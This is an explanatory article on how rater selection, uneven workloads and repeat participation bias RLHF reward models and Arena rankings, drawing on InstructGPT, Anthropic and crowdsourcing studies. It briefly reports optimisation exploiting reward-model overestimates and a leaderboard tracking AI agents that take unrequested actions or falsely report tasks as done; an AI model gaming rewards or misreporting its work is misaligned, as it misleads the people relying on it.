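# Sampling bias and learning effects among the human raters who train and compare AI models

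## How human comparisons become training rewards and model rankings

AI companies use people's choices between pairs of answers to help train and rank their language models. These people, called raters, may be hired contractors, workers on crowdsourcing sites, or members of the public who vote on a website. Sampling bias arises when raters differ systematically from the people whose judgments the data should represent, in ways that change the result. A learning effect is a change in a rater's speed, accuracy or standards that comes from having done the task before. Either can change which answers a model learns to give and which model ranks first.

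In one comparison, a person asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL replies "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The person prefers GPT-4's answer. A preference label records this choice, but not whether the person cared about the right name, the warning that the answer could be out of date, or the extra length. The exchange comes from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on 21 language models, and is the running example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026).

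### From choices to rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such labels to train language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the usual pattern. It describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT with about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores any answer. In the last step, the reward model replaced the raters and reproduced their peculiarities as it scored the language model's answers, and the training algorithm shifted the language model towards answers that scored well.

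The bridge from a choice to a score is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score s and makes the chance of choosing A over B depend only on the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Equal scores give a 50% win rate. The gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds of winning, which are the win rate divided by the loss rate. A 73% win rate means odds of 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7, and the logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. A gap of 2 corresponds to an 88% win rate, and a gap of 3 to 95%. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons with a baseline model trained only on the written examples, a gap of about 1.

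Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until this formula gives the raters' actual choices the highest possible probability. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the probabilities. The scores therefore have no natural zero and no threshold above which an answer counts as good enough. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero themselves, so they shifted the scores to make the contractors' example answers average zero.

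Training the language model only to maximise reward goes wrong because the reward model is just an estimate. Liu and colleagues point out that optimisation tends to favour answers whose quality the reward model overestimates, which can produce repetitive or padded text that scores well but that people dislike. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. A larger β makes the penalty stronger.

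How strongly the raters' preferences shape the trained model depends on β. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the exact solution, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, and raters prefer A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. With β at 1, the trained model gives A 2.7 times as often as B, which matches the raters. The ratio rises to 7.4 with β at 0.5 and to about 22,000 with β at 0.1. Real training only approximates this solution, but it can still turn a moderate majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model, so it matters a good deal who the raters are.

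Newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes them as training the model directly on the preference data. This removes one source of error, because no intermediate network has to generalise from the labels. Any errors in the labels remain, and standard direct preference optimisation still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula.

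### From choices to a leaderboard

The same formula ranks whole models. Arena is a public website that began in 2023 as a Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer it. The site reveals the models' names only after the visitor votes. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked for comparisons instead of marks out of ten because they saw no easy way to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. Each vote counts as a match result, and the Bradley-Terry fit gives every model a single score across all its matches.

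Arena reports scores on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds. A gap of 1 in the formula above equals about 174 points. For the first week of September 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from a Chinese technology site, listed Claude Fable 5 first with 1507 points and a version of Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1505, with margins of error of five and four points respectively. All of the top ten had at least 1492. A 2-point gap means that voters would pick the leader 50.3% of the time, and a 15-point gap means 52.2%. A bias of about two percentage points in the votes could therefore account for the whole gap between first and tenth place.

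Beside each model's rank, Arena prints the best and worst rank that the margins of error allow. Those margins account only for chance variation from a limited number of votes, so they would be just as narrow if every vote came from the same unrepresentative group.

The same limit applies to the weights in the ranking method that Chiang and colleagues published. The site showed evenly matched models together more often, because close contests need more votes to settle. The method corrects for this by weighting each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would show that pair. It has no similar correction for who chooses to vote, and Arena's *FAQ* invites people to vote as often as they like.

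Voters on Chatbot Arena could choose "A is better", "B is better", "tie" or "both are bad". The first three are relative verdicts on the two answers, while "both are bad" is an absolute verdict based on the voter's own standard. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes that standard as a threshold: the voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls below it. If a voter privately scores A at 6 and B at 5, for example, they pick A when their threshold is 4. When their threshold is 7, they still prefer A but choose "both are bad", so the preference goes unrecorded.

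Raters give absolute verdicts fairly often. Of the 1.8 million blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024 that Chen and colleagues examined, 17.0% were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties. Training can also use absolute verdicts. Raheja and Pochhi describe one method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, that learns from "good" and "bad" labels on single answers.

### What the arithmetic assumes about raters

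Reading a fitted score as a fact about people in general assumes that the raters are representative of the target population, meaning the people whose judgments the data should reflect. Suppose six raters in ten always prefer short answers and four always prefer long ones. The formula gives short answers a lead of about 0.4. If the target population splits the other way, long answers should lead by about 0.4 instead. Even a million more labels from the same raters would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. The problem also can't be detected from the labels alone. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot recover the mix of tastes behind them, so a group with divided tastes can produce the same data as a group whose members all share the same mildly uncertain preference.

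Non-random selection usually breaks this assumption. For example, a bus company that surveys people at its bus stops will hear little from former riders who bought a car.

The calculations also count a rater's first and five-hundredth choices as the same kind of evidence, though repeated exposure may have changed how the rater judges. A teacher halfway through forty essays marks faster than at the start, and perhaps more harshly, having learned from the early essays what the class can do. Rater drift is any change over time in how raters judge the same material. A learning effect is one cause, but fatigue or news of a better model elsewhere could also produce it.

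The remaining assumption is that raters' errors are independent. Random errors mostly add noise to the scores, but errors that favour the same kind of answer, such as the longer one or the one on the left, add up. Labels can also share errors because one person produced them in one sitting. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, and a single ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled these comparisons together as if they were independent data points, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from each prompt together.

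Unreliable labels are a more basic problem. Someone choosing between two nearly identical white paints may pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and neither choice reveals much about their taste. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF depends on the assumption that raters already hold a preference and that the task captures it. They accept that this is plausible where one answer is clearly better, as with a question about the South African president. They doubt it for value-laden or unfamiliar questions, where raters may make up a preference on the spot.

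### Telling changed raters from different raters

A company that wants to know whether practice makes raters stricter could compare newcomers with veterans. This is a between-subjects design, in which each person is in only one condition and the groups are compared. But veterans are the raters who chose to stay, and they may have been strict from the start. Randomly assigning who gets the practice addresses this problem, because any initial differences between the groups are then due to chance.

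Alternatively, a within-subjects design compares the same people before and after, so each person's fixed habits cancel out. Other changes during that time do not cancel out, and neither does the effect of the earlier task on the later one. That effect is a problem for most experiments, but it is what a study of learning effects is designed to measure.

Chen and colleagues used both designs on Arena's records. They compared votes that the same person cast more than a month apart on the same pair of unchanged models, and they compared the first recorded votes of people who arrived on different dates. Voters chose when to vote, so neither comparison randomly assigned people to dates, and the researchers had to rule out other explanations, such as harder prompts, one at a time.

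A pairwise vote is a small within-subjects experiment. The same person judges both answers, so a voter's harshness applies to both and largely cancels out. On Arena, the platform also picks the models, which stops fans of a company from steering votes towards its products. Neither feature makes the voters representative of a wider population. Random assignment gives a fair comparison among the people who took part, but the result would generalize to a target population only if the voters were randomly selected from it.

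### Where human comparisons still enter

Human raters now do less of the judging. In AI feedback, a language model picks the better answer instead of a person. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer and assign the reward without a judge. Liu and colleagues call such checkable rewards "complementary" to RLHF, because they apply only where correctness can be tested and don't cover qualities like tone and helpfulness.

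Companies disclose little about how they mix human feedback with other sources of training data. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study with Anthropic researchers among its authors, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note that training after the initial stage has moved well beyond human feedback alone and often includes synthetic data generated from written principles, but that human feedback "continues to play a central role". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) goes further, saying that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF and that there is little transparency about the process. Both papers make these claims in background sections without measuring them, and neither gives the share of training that relies on human feedback.

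Human raters don't necessarily have less influence when they supply a smaller share of the labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) considers a modest set of human labels alongside a larger, cheaper set from an AI judge. It defines bias as any difference between the AI's preferences and the human ones, so the human labels are the standard for correcting the AI's. If the few people who provided them are unrepresentative, even a perfect correction would make all the AI labels reflect those people's preferences.

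The human role is easier to see in evaluation. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major lab uses Arena and that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. By October the company had added a leaderboard for conduct, which covers behaviour such as taking actions the user did not ask for and falsely reporting a task as done, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Companies also run private versions of Arena's voting. In NVIDIA's tool, annotators compare two anonymous outputs, for example about a driving clip, and can mark a preference as strong, reject both outputs or skip the match.

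Training and ranking also use some of the same votes. Arena tells visitors in *How It Works* that their votes help shape the public leaderboards and that it shares some of their feedback with model developers, who use it to build better models "for people like you".

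## What uncontrolled recruitment does to experiments on crowd platforms

Psychologists and computer scientists hired crowd workers for experiments well before AI companies needed preference labels in bulk, and they ran into the same problems. The effects of a changing crowd are easier to measure in these experiments than with preferences, because the tasks often have a right answer and software can time each response. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2020) measured these effects in *Challenges and strategies for running controlled crowdsourcing experiments* by running part of an experiment without the usual safeguards.

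### The experiment as planned

The experiment tested whether highlighting the relevant passages of a text helps people classify it. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) describes the full version of the experiment. Workers on Figure Eight, a crowdsourcing platform that later became Appen, read a document and answered a question about it, such as whether a scientific abstract described a study of older adults or whether a product review was about a book.

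One of the six conditions had no highlights. In four others, 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the documents had useful highlights, and the rest had irrelevant or misleading ones. The sixth merged the highlights that several people had made for each document. With three datasets and three document lengths, this made 54 combinations.

The experiment was planned as a between-subjects design, in which a representative sample of the platform's workers would each be randomly assigned to one condition and see documents of only one length. A worker could judge up to 18 documents, on six pages of three. The first page contained only gold questions, which are test items with known answers, and each later page had one gold question hidden among the ordinary documents.

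Figure Eight had no built-in way to run such a design. It could publish a task, restrict it to certain countries and check answers to the gold questions, but it treated every task as a separate job. A researcher therefore had to publish one task for each combination of condition and document length, or 18 for a single dataset, and a worker who finished one could open the next.

### What happened without controls

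Ramírez and colleagues published 16 of these tasks for one dataset and collected 6,993 votes, each a judgment on one document, from 631 workers. They say in one place that the tasks ran sequentially and in another that they ran in parallel, so it is unclear how much the conditions also differed in timing.

Results varied a lot with when a task was run. In one condition, decision time fell from 24 seconds in the first run to 14 seconds in the second. Both figures cover only new workers, so practice on this task can't explain the drop. Ramírez and colleagues attribute such swings to time zones. American workers may be at their busiest when Indian workers are just starting their day, so a task published at a different hour reaches different people. That is plausible, but they give this pair of runs as an example and don't say how many workers were in each, so chance could account for some of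 the gap.

Even so, a drop of 42% between two runs of the same condition is about as large as the effect the experiment was designed to measure. In controlled tests, Ramírez and colleagues found that highlighting cut the median decision time by 44% with longer pages, from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds, and by 34% with more pages. A researcher who ran the version without highlights in the morning and the highlighted version at night could have found a similar benefit even if the highlights did nothing.

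The judgments were also unevenly spread across countries. Workers in Venezuela supplied 28.5% of them, those in Egypt 11.8% and those in Ukraine 7.8%, or 48.1% in total. These are shares of judgments, not workers, so a fairly small number of very active workers in Venezuela could have produced the first figure. The share of judgments is still the relevant measure for a rater pool, where people count in proportion to the labels they give. In an experiment, the imbalance does the most damage when it differs between conditions. If workers in Venezuela fill one condition and workers in Egypt another, the result is partly a comparison of two countries.

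The best-known figure from the run, 38%, is less clear. Ramírez and colleagues first describe it as the share of workers who returned, but later as the share of contributions that a researcher would have to discard. *CrowdHub* (Ramírez, Degiacomi and colleagues, 2019), an earlier account of the same run, also gives it as the share of the dataset to discard. Ramírez's doctoral thesis, *Strategies for addressing performance concerns and bias* (2021), uses both definitions. The figure would mean about 240 returning workers under the first definition, or about 2,660 unusable votes under the second. The two percentages need not match, because people who do several tasks cast more votes than people who do one. The share of votes fits better with the team's summary of the damage as a 38% loss in the usefulness of the data.

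Returning workers were faster than new ones but no more accurate. Their speed may not be due to learning, since they chose to come back. The accuracy result is also weak evidence, because accuracy hardly changed in any of the team's experiments, whatever they varied.

Ramírez and colleagues also report that 30% of workers returned to a different condition, but don't say whether that means 30% of all workers or of returning workers. Workers who switched between a condition with highlights and the one without, in either direction, decided faster than new workers. Those who moved from bad highlights to good ones took longer, possibly because they had stopped trusting the highlights. Workers who lost their highlights were more accurate than both new workers and those who returned to the same condition.

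### Why crossing conditions does more harm than returning

Suppose new workers need 30 seconds per document without highlights and 20 seconds with them, and practice saves a returning worker 5 seconds either way. If half the workers in each condition have done that condition before, the averages fall to 27.5 and 17.5 seconds. The difference is still the correct 10 seconds.

Suppose the condition without highlights runs first, and half the workers in the highlighted condition come from it. The average time without highlights stays at 30 seconds while the average with highlights falls to 17.5, so highlighting appears to save 12.5 seconds. If those workers instead come from a condition with bad highlights, and distrust slows them by 5 seconds overall, the average with highlights rises to 22.5 seconds and the apparent saving shrinks to 7.5. Whether the experiment overstates or understates the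 saving therefore depends on which conditions the workers took part in earlier.

Workers who stay in one condition mainly reduce the number of independent observations, because two judgments from one person tell a researcher less than two judgments from different people. Suppose each worker gives m judgments, and any two judgments by the same worker have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average is then larger than it would be with independent judgments by this factor, which statisticians call the design effect:

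1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten judgments per worker and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. A thousand judgments from 100 people therefore carry about as much information as 357 independent ones. A researcher who counts them as a thousand will report margins of error that are too narrow, but the estimate itself will not be biased.

This relies on practice having the same effect in every condition, and the highlighting experiment gives some reason to doubt that. Ramírez and colleagues found that workers with highlights made fewer mistakes as they progressed through the pages, while workers without highlights did not. Workers who saw only useless highlights were at least as fast as those who saw none, and the researchers think these workers had learned to ignore the highlights. Experience can therefore change the size of a difference between conditions even when nobody switches conditions. The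 results of an experiment full of returning workers might be right for experienced people but not for newcomers.

### Experienced participants in psychology

Psychologists have tested repeated participation more directly. Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues (*Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*, 2015) invited people who had completed 12 experimental tasks to repeat them a few days, a week or a month later. Some stayed in the same condition and others switched. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant*, the average effect fell from 0.82 to 0.63 standard deviations. The drop was largest for those who switched, which fits the pattern on Figure Eight.

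After a drop of that size, an experiment would need about 70% more people to have the same chance of detecting the effect, because the number of participants required varies with the inverse square of the effect's size. Chandler and colleagues had no direct evidence of the cause, but they suggest practice, further thought about the material between sessions, or a wish to perform in a certain way.

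Some effects don't shrink when people repeat an experiment. Nine standard experiments on perception, memory and language produced equally large effects when the same people repeated them on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, although responses were often faster. In those experiments each person went through all the conditions, and the purpose was hard to guess. Experience seems to matter more when people can work out what a question is for. A well-known example is the puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Mechanical Turk workers who had taken part in more studies did better on the familiar set of puzzles that includes this one, but no better on new puzzles with the same structure, because they had learned particular questions and had not become more careful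 thinkers.

### How many people a researcher can reach

The same people take part in experiments more often when the pool is small. Amazon advertised more than 500,000 registered workers on Mechanical Turk. *The Average Laboratory Samples a Population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers* (Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues, 2015) estimated how many of them a researcher could reach, using capture-recapture, an ecologists' method for counting animals. For example, someone catches five fish in a pond, tags them and puts them back. The next day they catch four fish, and one of them has a tag. Tagged fish therefore probably make up about a quarter of the pond, so the pond holds about 20.

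The capture-recapture method used to estimate animal populations can also estimate the size of a crowd platform's worker pool. In spring 2015, two researchers ran large surveys on Mechanical Turk at the same time. One reached 9,950 workers and the other 3,014, with 1,839 people doing both. Multiplying the two sample sizes and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated pool of about 16,300 workers.

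For their main estimate, Stewart and colleagues combined the records of seven laboratories in the United States, Europe and Australia, covering 33,408 workers from January 2012 to March 2015. They used a version of the method that allows for people joining and leaving. The average laboratory could reach about 7,300 workers in any three months. About a quarter of them left every three months, so half had gone after about seven months. Of the workers in the records, 36% had taken part in studies for more than one laboratory.

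Offering more money did not enlarge the pool of workers, which was an estimated 8,400 at the lowest hourly rates and 6,200 at the highest. Larger batches did reach more people, with the estimate rising from 3,400 for the smallest to 11,400 for the largest. Stewart and colleagues think very active workers take new tasks quickly and crowd out the others, which would explain both results. A researcher who posts many small batches may therefore keep hiring the same people.

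Such eager workers also inflate the overlap between catches, which makes the pool look smaller than it is. To check this, Stewart and colleagues removed people who appeared in ten or more of the 13 quarters. Their estimate for all seven laboratories together rose only slightly, from 11,800 to 12,400.

Later data suggest that the site is much bigger. Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, used the records of TurkPrime, a company that helps researchers run studies on Mechanical Turk. They counted 250,810 people who had completed at least one task through the company, and between 15,000 and 30,000 active American workers each month. But the most active 5.7% of workers completed 42.2% of the tasks. A small group can therefore do much of the work even on a large site, so the two studies conflict less than their headline numbers suggest.

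### The controls and what they cost

For the full highlighting experiment, Ramírez and colleagues built their own controls. When a worker opened the task, a script in the page fetched the condition to show from an outside server. The team recognised workers by browser fingerprinting, which identifies visitors from their browser and device settings. The server assigned each new worker at random to one of the conditions with the fewest workers so far. It gave returning workers their earlier condition or blocked them with a message explaining why. All the conditions could then run at the same time, so a change in the crowd during the day would affect them equally.

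Blocking repeat participants takes programming, a server and a willingness to turn people away. It is also error-prone, since a worker who switches browsers can look new and two people who share a computer can look like one. Mechanical Turk makes blocking easier because every worker has a permanent ID, and a researcher can bar the IDs of earlier participants. With either method, each experiment leaves fewer eligible workers for the next. If 7,300 workers are reachable, seven experiments that each need 1,000 new people would use up almost all of them until others joined.

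Workers can also leave after they've been randomly assigned to a condition. In the highlighting test with longer pages, only 23% of the workers assigned to the condition without highlights went ahead with the task, compared with 41% of those assigned to highlights. Ramírez and colleagues suspect that the people who stayed without highlights were more committed, which would have made that condition look better than it should.

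Controlling for country took more manual work. The team sorted countries into three groups, each containing one of the three countries that had supplied the most workers in pilot studies. They also divided the day into morning, afternoon and night. In each slot, each group of countries worked on documents of one length, and the groups swapped lengths in the next slot. This gave every document length a mix of countries and stopped workers from moving straight from short documents to long ones. Ramírez and colleagues call the procedure "tedious but effective", though it only balanced the workers across document lengths and did not make the crowd representative.

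Of the controls, spreading the work over time caused the most delay. The team repeated the tasks over five weeks, in runs of two to five days. The first of the three highlighting experiments alone collected 14,085 judgments from 1,337 workers. Before the controls were in place, the team had already wasted part of its budget on workers who took part in several of the preparatory tasks.

With CrowdHub, the team tried to turn all this into software that others could use. A researcher draws the experiment as a diagram, and the program publishes the tasks. In the full design, it also enforces the rules on returning workers, closes a task to a country once its quota is full, and pauses and resumes the work on a schedule. Only part of this existed by 2020, when Ramírez and colleagues listed control of returning workers among the working features, but not the country quotas or the scheduler. The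 program ran on Figure Eight and on Toloka, which the Russian company Yandex owned, but support for Mechanical Turk was unfinished. The team had not yet tested whether CrowdHub helped other researchers.

They also don't report what they would have concluded about highlighting from the uncontrolled run. Their figures show how badly recruitment can distort a comparison, but not how much of that distortion each control removes. They say their case may be extreme.

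Results obtained with controls on one platform are also a poor guide to results on another. Ramírez and colleagues cite a study by Qarout and colleagues in which Mechanical Turk workers did the same task significantly faster than Figure Eight workers. Even a single platform can contain several crowds. An expert interviewed for *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* (Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that Figure Eight passed tasks on to dozens of other platforms, and that very few papers mention this.

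Readers of published experiments usually can't tell whether the researchers dealt with these problems. The same team examined 171 papers from major computer science conferences between 2013 and 2020. Only 27.1% of the papers where returning workers could have been an issue explained how the researchers handled them. Just 14.6% gave the period in which the experiment ran, and 12.9% explicitly described how they sampled workers. Some of the others may have used controls without mentioning them. The team responded with a checklist that asks researchers to report these details, along with others such as pay, instructions and excluded data.

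### Choosing between new workers and reliable ones

Researchers often filter workers for quality, which can again skew the sample toward experienced workers. A common rule on Mechanical Turk admits only people who have completed at least 100 tasks and had 95% of their work approved. Robinson and colleagues found that about 35% of workers had completed fewer than 100 tasks, so the rule excludes many newcomers.

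Robinson and colleagues tested whether the usual rule for choosing workers was necessary by comparing people who had completed fewer than 50 tasks with a sample chosen by that rule. They compared the groups on attention checks, the consistency of answers to a personality questionnaire, and whether well-established experimental effects appeared. They concluded that researchers could recruit inexperienced people without sacrificing data quality, and they recommend limiting the number of very experienced workers or recruiting set numbers from each level of experience. Prolific, another recruitment platform, had already made a version of this possible in 2016 by adding a filter for the number of studies a participant had completed. Damer (2016), in *New prescreening filter*, presented the filter as a response to the finding on shrinking effects.

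That advice may no longer be safe on Mechanical Turk. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025) recruited more than 1,300 American workers between May and September 2024 for *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*. Some faced no entry requirement, some needed a 95% approval rate, and some held the "master" status that Amazon gives to workers with a strong record. Workers answered every question twice, in different words, along with simple checks such as whether a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad.

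Master workers almost never failed the checks and answered consistently. The other two groups failed many checks, gave unreliable answers and tended to choose the same response repeatedly. In a pilot, the strictest set of checks excluded 80–85% of them, and the approval requirement made little difference. Researchers therefore can't assume that an open call in 2024 reached the same sort of crowd as one in 2019. Shimoni and Axelrod did not sort people by experience, so their results don't show that newcomers are careless.

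Hiring only master workers has its own drawbacks. They are experienced by definition, and the two master groups in the main comparisons had just 59 and 53 people. They were also much older, averaging about 45 in the first experiment, compared with 33 among workers who faced no requirement. Shimoni and Axelrod recommend them mainly for studies that need neither a large sample nor people new to the material.

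## Who labels the comparisons that train models

The first highlighting experiment on Figure Eight used more than 1,300 workers, but OpenAI and Anthropic trained their early assistants largely on the judgments of a few dozen people. Who those people were, and how much each contributed, depended on the agency that supplied them, the project's country and language requirements, a test, the company's decisions about whom to keep, and the workers' own decisions about how much work to take on. Each of these is a form of selection, even when its only purpose is to find careful workers.

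### The teams OpenAI hired

In 2020 OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using people's choices between two summaries of the same post. It recruited raters through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling companies Scale and Lionbridge. New raters began with paid training, where they were sometimes shown immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and it dismissed the weakest performers during the project.

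On one set of comparisons, these raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. These figures don't show whether the training taught the raters the researchers' standard or the threshold kept people who already shared it. In a voluntary survey that 21 raters answered, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and nobody was 60 or older.

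The 40 or so contractors who worked on InstructGPT two years later came from Upwork and Scale. Ouyang and colleagues focused their screening test on sensitive material because customers' prompts could be toxic, violent or political. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model answers, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels on both tasks. The researchers also scored candidates' own answers to sensitive prompts out of seven, with a pass mark of about six. Finally, candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it used this last question to assemble a team that could cover a range of groups. The researchers treated the cutoffs as flexible and made the final choice subjectively.

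Only 19 contractors answered the demographic survey, a little under half the team. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35. With so few replies, one person's answer can shift a percentage by more than five points, and the people who replied may differ from those who didn't.

More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, and the researchers generally told raters to skip anything they lacked the expertise to judge. The prompts were also subject to selection bias. Most came from OpenAI's customers, and for much of the project new customers joined from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's own employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the group towards the company's networks.

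The InstructGPT researchers tested whether the model had merely learned the tastes of the raters who trained it. They hired a second group from the same vendors, gave it no screening test and kept its labels out of the training data. These people preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. The researchers also split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on labels from four groups at a time. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the left-out group.

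This is good evidence that the model had not just memorised the quirks of 40 individuals. It is weaker evidence that those 40 were the right people, since both groups came from the same vendors. GPT-3 was also easy to beat. Raters chose the largest InstructGPT model over it 85% of the time, and most people would probably notice a difference that large whatever their background. Comparing two competent answers to a contested question would have been a harder test.

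### The most active workers at Anthropic

Anthropic relied less on formal tests. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which a worker typed a request, saw two replies, picked the more helpful one and carried on the conversation. In a second version, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

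The researchers invited Mechanical Turk workers who lived in the United States and held Amazon's master status. These were two of the strongest filters on the pool, and the researchers chose them after informal spot checks suggested that data from the site's general and international workers was considerably worse. They did not study the difference systematically.

The team then found that roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers read their conversations and made a list of "select" workers, based mainly on how sophisticated and varied the writing was. They had guessed that people who write well also judge answers well. Because they evaluated only the most prolific workers, a good writer who worked only an hour a week had little chance of making the list.

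If 20 people produce 80% of the labels and another 100 produce the rest, with the work split equally within each group, each person in the first group supplies 4% of the labels and each person in the second supplies 0.2%. One member of the first group then has as much influence on the reward model as 20 members of the second.

Even after selection, raters' choices about how much to work affected whose judgments were collected. Anthropic later had about 30 select workers, roughly half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork. The Mechanical Turk half usually supplied 80 to 85% of the group's weekly comparisons, so its average member contributed about four to six times as much as the average Upwork member. Bai and colleagues explain that Mechanical Turk workers opted into more work, and that payment per task encouraged them to finish conversations quickly, while Upwork workers could earn an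 hourly rate. The way raters are paid can therefore change each group's share of the comparisons, even when the pool's membership stays the same.

InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from customers, but Anthropic's workers wrote their own, so more active workers also had more influence over the topics in the data. The researchers then dropped every comparison in which the worker had expressed only the weakest preference, which would have removed more labels from cautious workers than from emphatic ones.

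The survey of Anthropic's workers drew replies from 28 select workers and 115 others. None of the select workers who replied was over 54, compared with about 16% of the others. White people made up 68% of the select group and 82% of the others. Bai and colleagues found that the reward model's scores predicted workers' choices well, and say the same should hold for other people who use the assistant if the workers are representative of them.

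### What a test of agreement removes

Anthropic did not screen its workers by how often they agreed with its researchers. When the researchers later checked about 320 comparisons, they and the workers had agreed about 63% of the time, below the 75% that OpenAI had looked for in its candidates. Low agreement can have different causes, so this gap alone does not show that Anthropic's labels were worse.

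Suppose raters must agree with the researchers on 75% of test items to pass. Ana shares the researchers' views and agrees with them on 90% of items when she pays attention, but she guesses on half the test, so she scores 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. Ben reads every item carefully but also scores 70%, because he likes blunter answers than the researchers do. Rejecting both removes Ana's noise from the data, but it also removes Ben's point of view, along with everyone else who shares it. Agreement alone can't distinguish a careless rater from a careful one with different preferences. Showing them the same items again would help, because Ben would mostly repeat his choices and Ana would not.

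Difficult questions also lower agreement. When Anthropic asked workers to review each other's conversations, those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. If the company had dismissed the workers with the lowest scores, it would have lost some of its most ambitious conversations.

The benefits of this kind of screening are also uncertain. In OpenAI's summarisation project, leaving out the raters with poorer agreement did not make the reward model more accurate. Raters in InstructGPT's unscreened second group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened team. This suggests that a company can get consistent raters from the same vendors without screening them. It doesn't show that screening lowered agreement, because the second group produced no training data and may have judged easier comparisons.

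Agreement is a fair test of raters when a question has a right answer. A rater who keeps choosing the wrong name for the South African president is making mistakes, and a company loses nothing by catching them. Applying the same pass mark to questions of taste, politeness or politics causes problems.

### How the make-up of a pool changes a model

In a hypothetical example, a prompt has two possible answers and the target population divides equally into two groups. People in group A choose answer 1 in 80% of comparisons, and people in group B choose it in 30%, so the population chooses it in 55%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is the logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or 0.20, in favour of answer 1.

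Now suppose that only 20% of the labels come from group A. This can happen even when the two groups are the same size, if each member of group B does four times as much work as each member of group A. That is about the smallest imbalance between Anthropic's two sets of select workers, though there is no evidence that those two sets had different tastes. Answer 1 now wins 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30%, or 40%, of the comparisons, and the gap becomes −0.41.

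Training can magnify the difference. The table below uses the exact solution for training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It sets the penalty's weight, β, at 0.1 and assumes that the starting model is equally likely to give either answer.

| Share of labels from group A | Labels favouring answer 1 | Reward gap | Trained model gives answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | +0.20 | 88% |
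| 45% | 52.5% | +0.10 | 73% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 35% | 47.5% | −0.10 | 27% |
| 20% | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |

A shift of 15 percentage points in the labels moves the model's behaviour by 86 points. The model's preferred answer changes once group A's share of the labels falls below 40%, so even a modest skew near that threshold can change the answer.

More labels from the same pool would make the estimate more precise without correcting its bias. The margin of error around an estimate of 40% is about three percentage points with 1,000 independent labels and about 0.3 points with 100,000.

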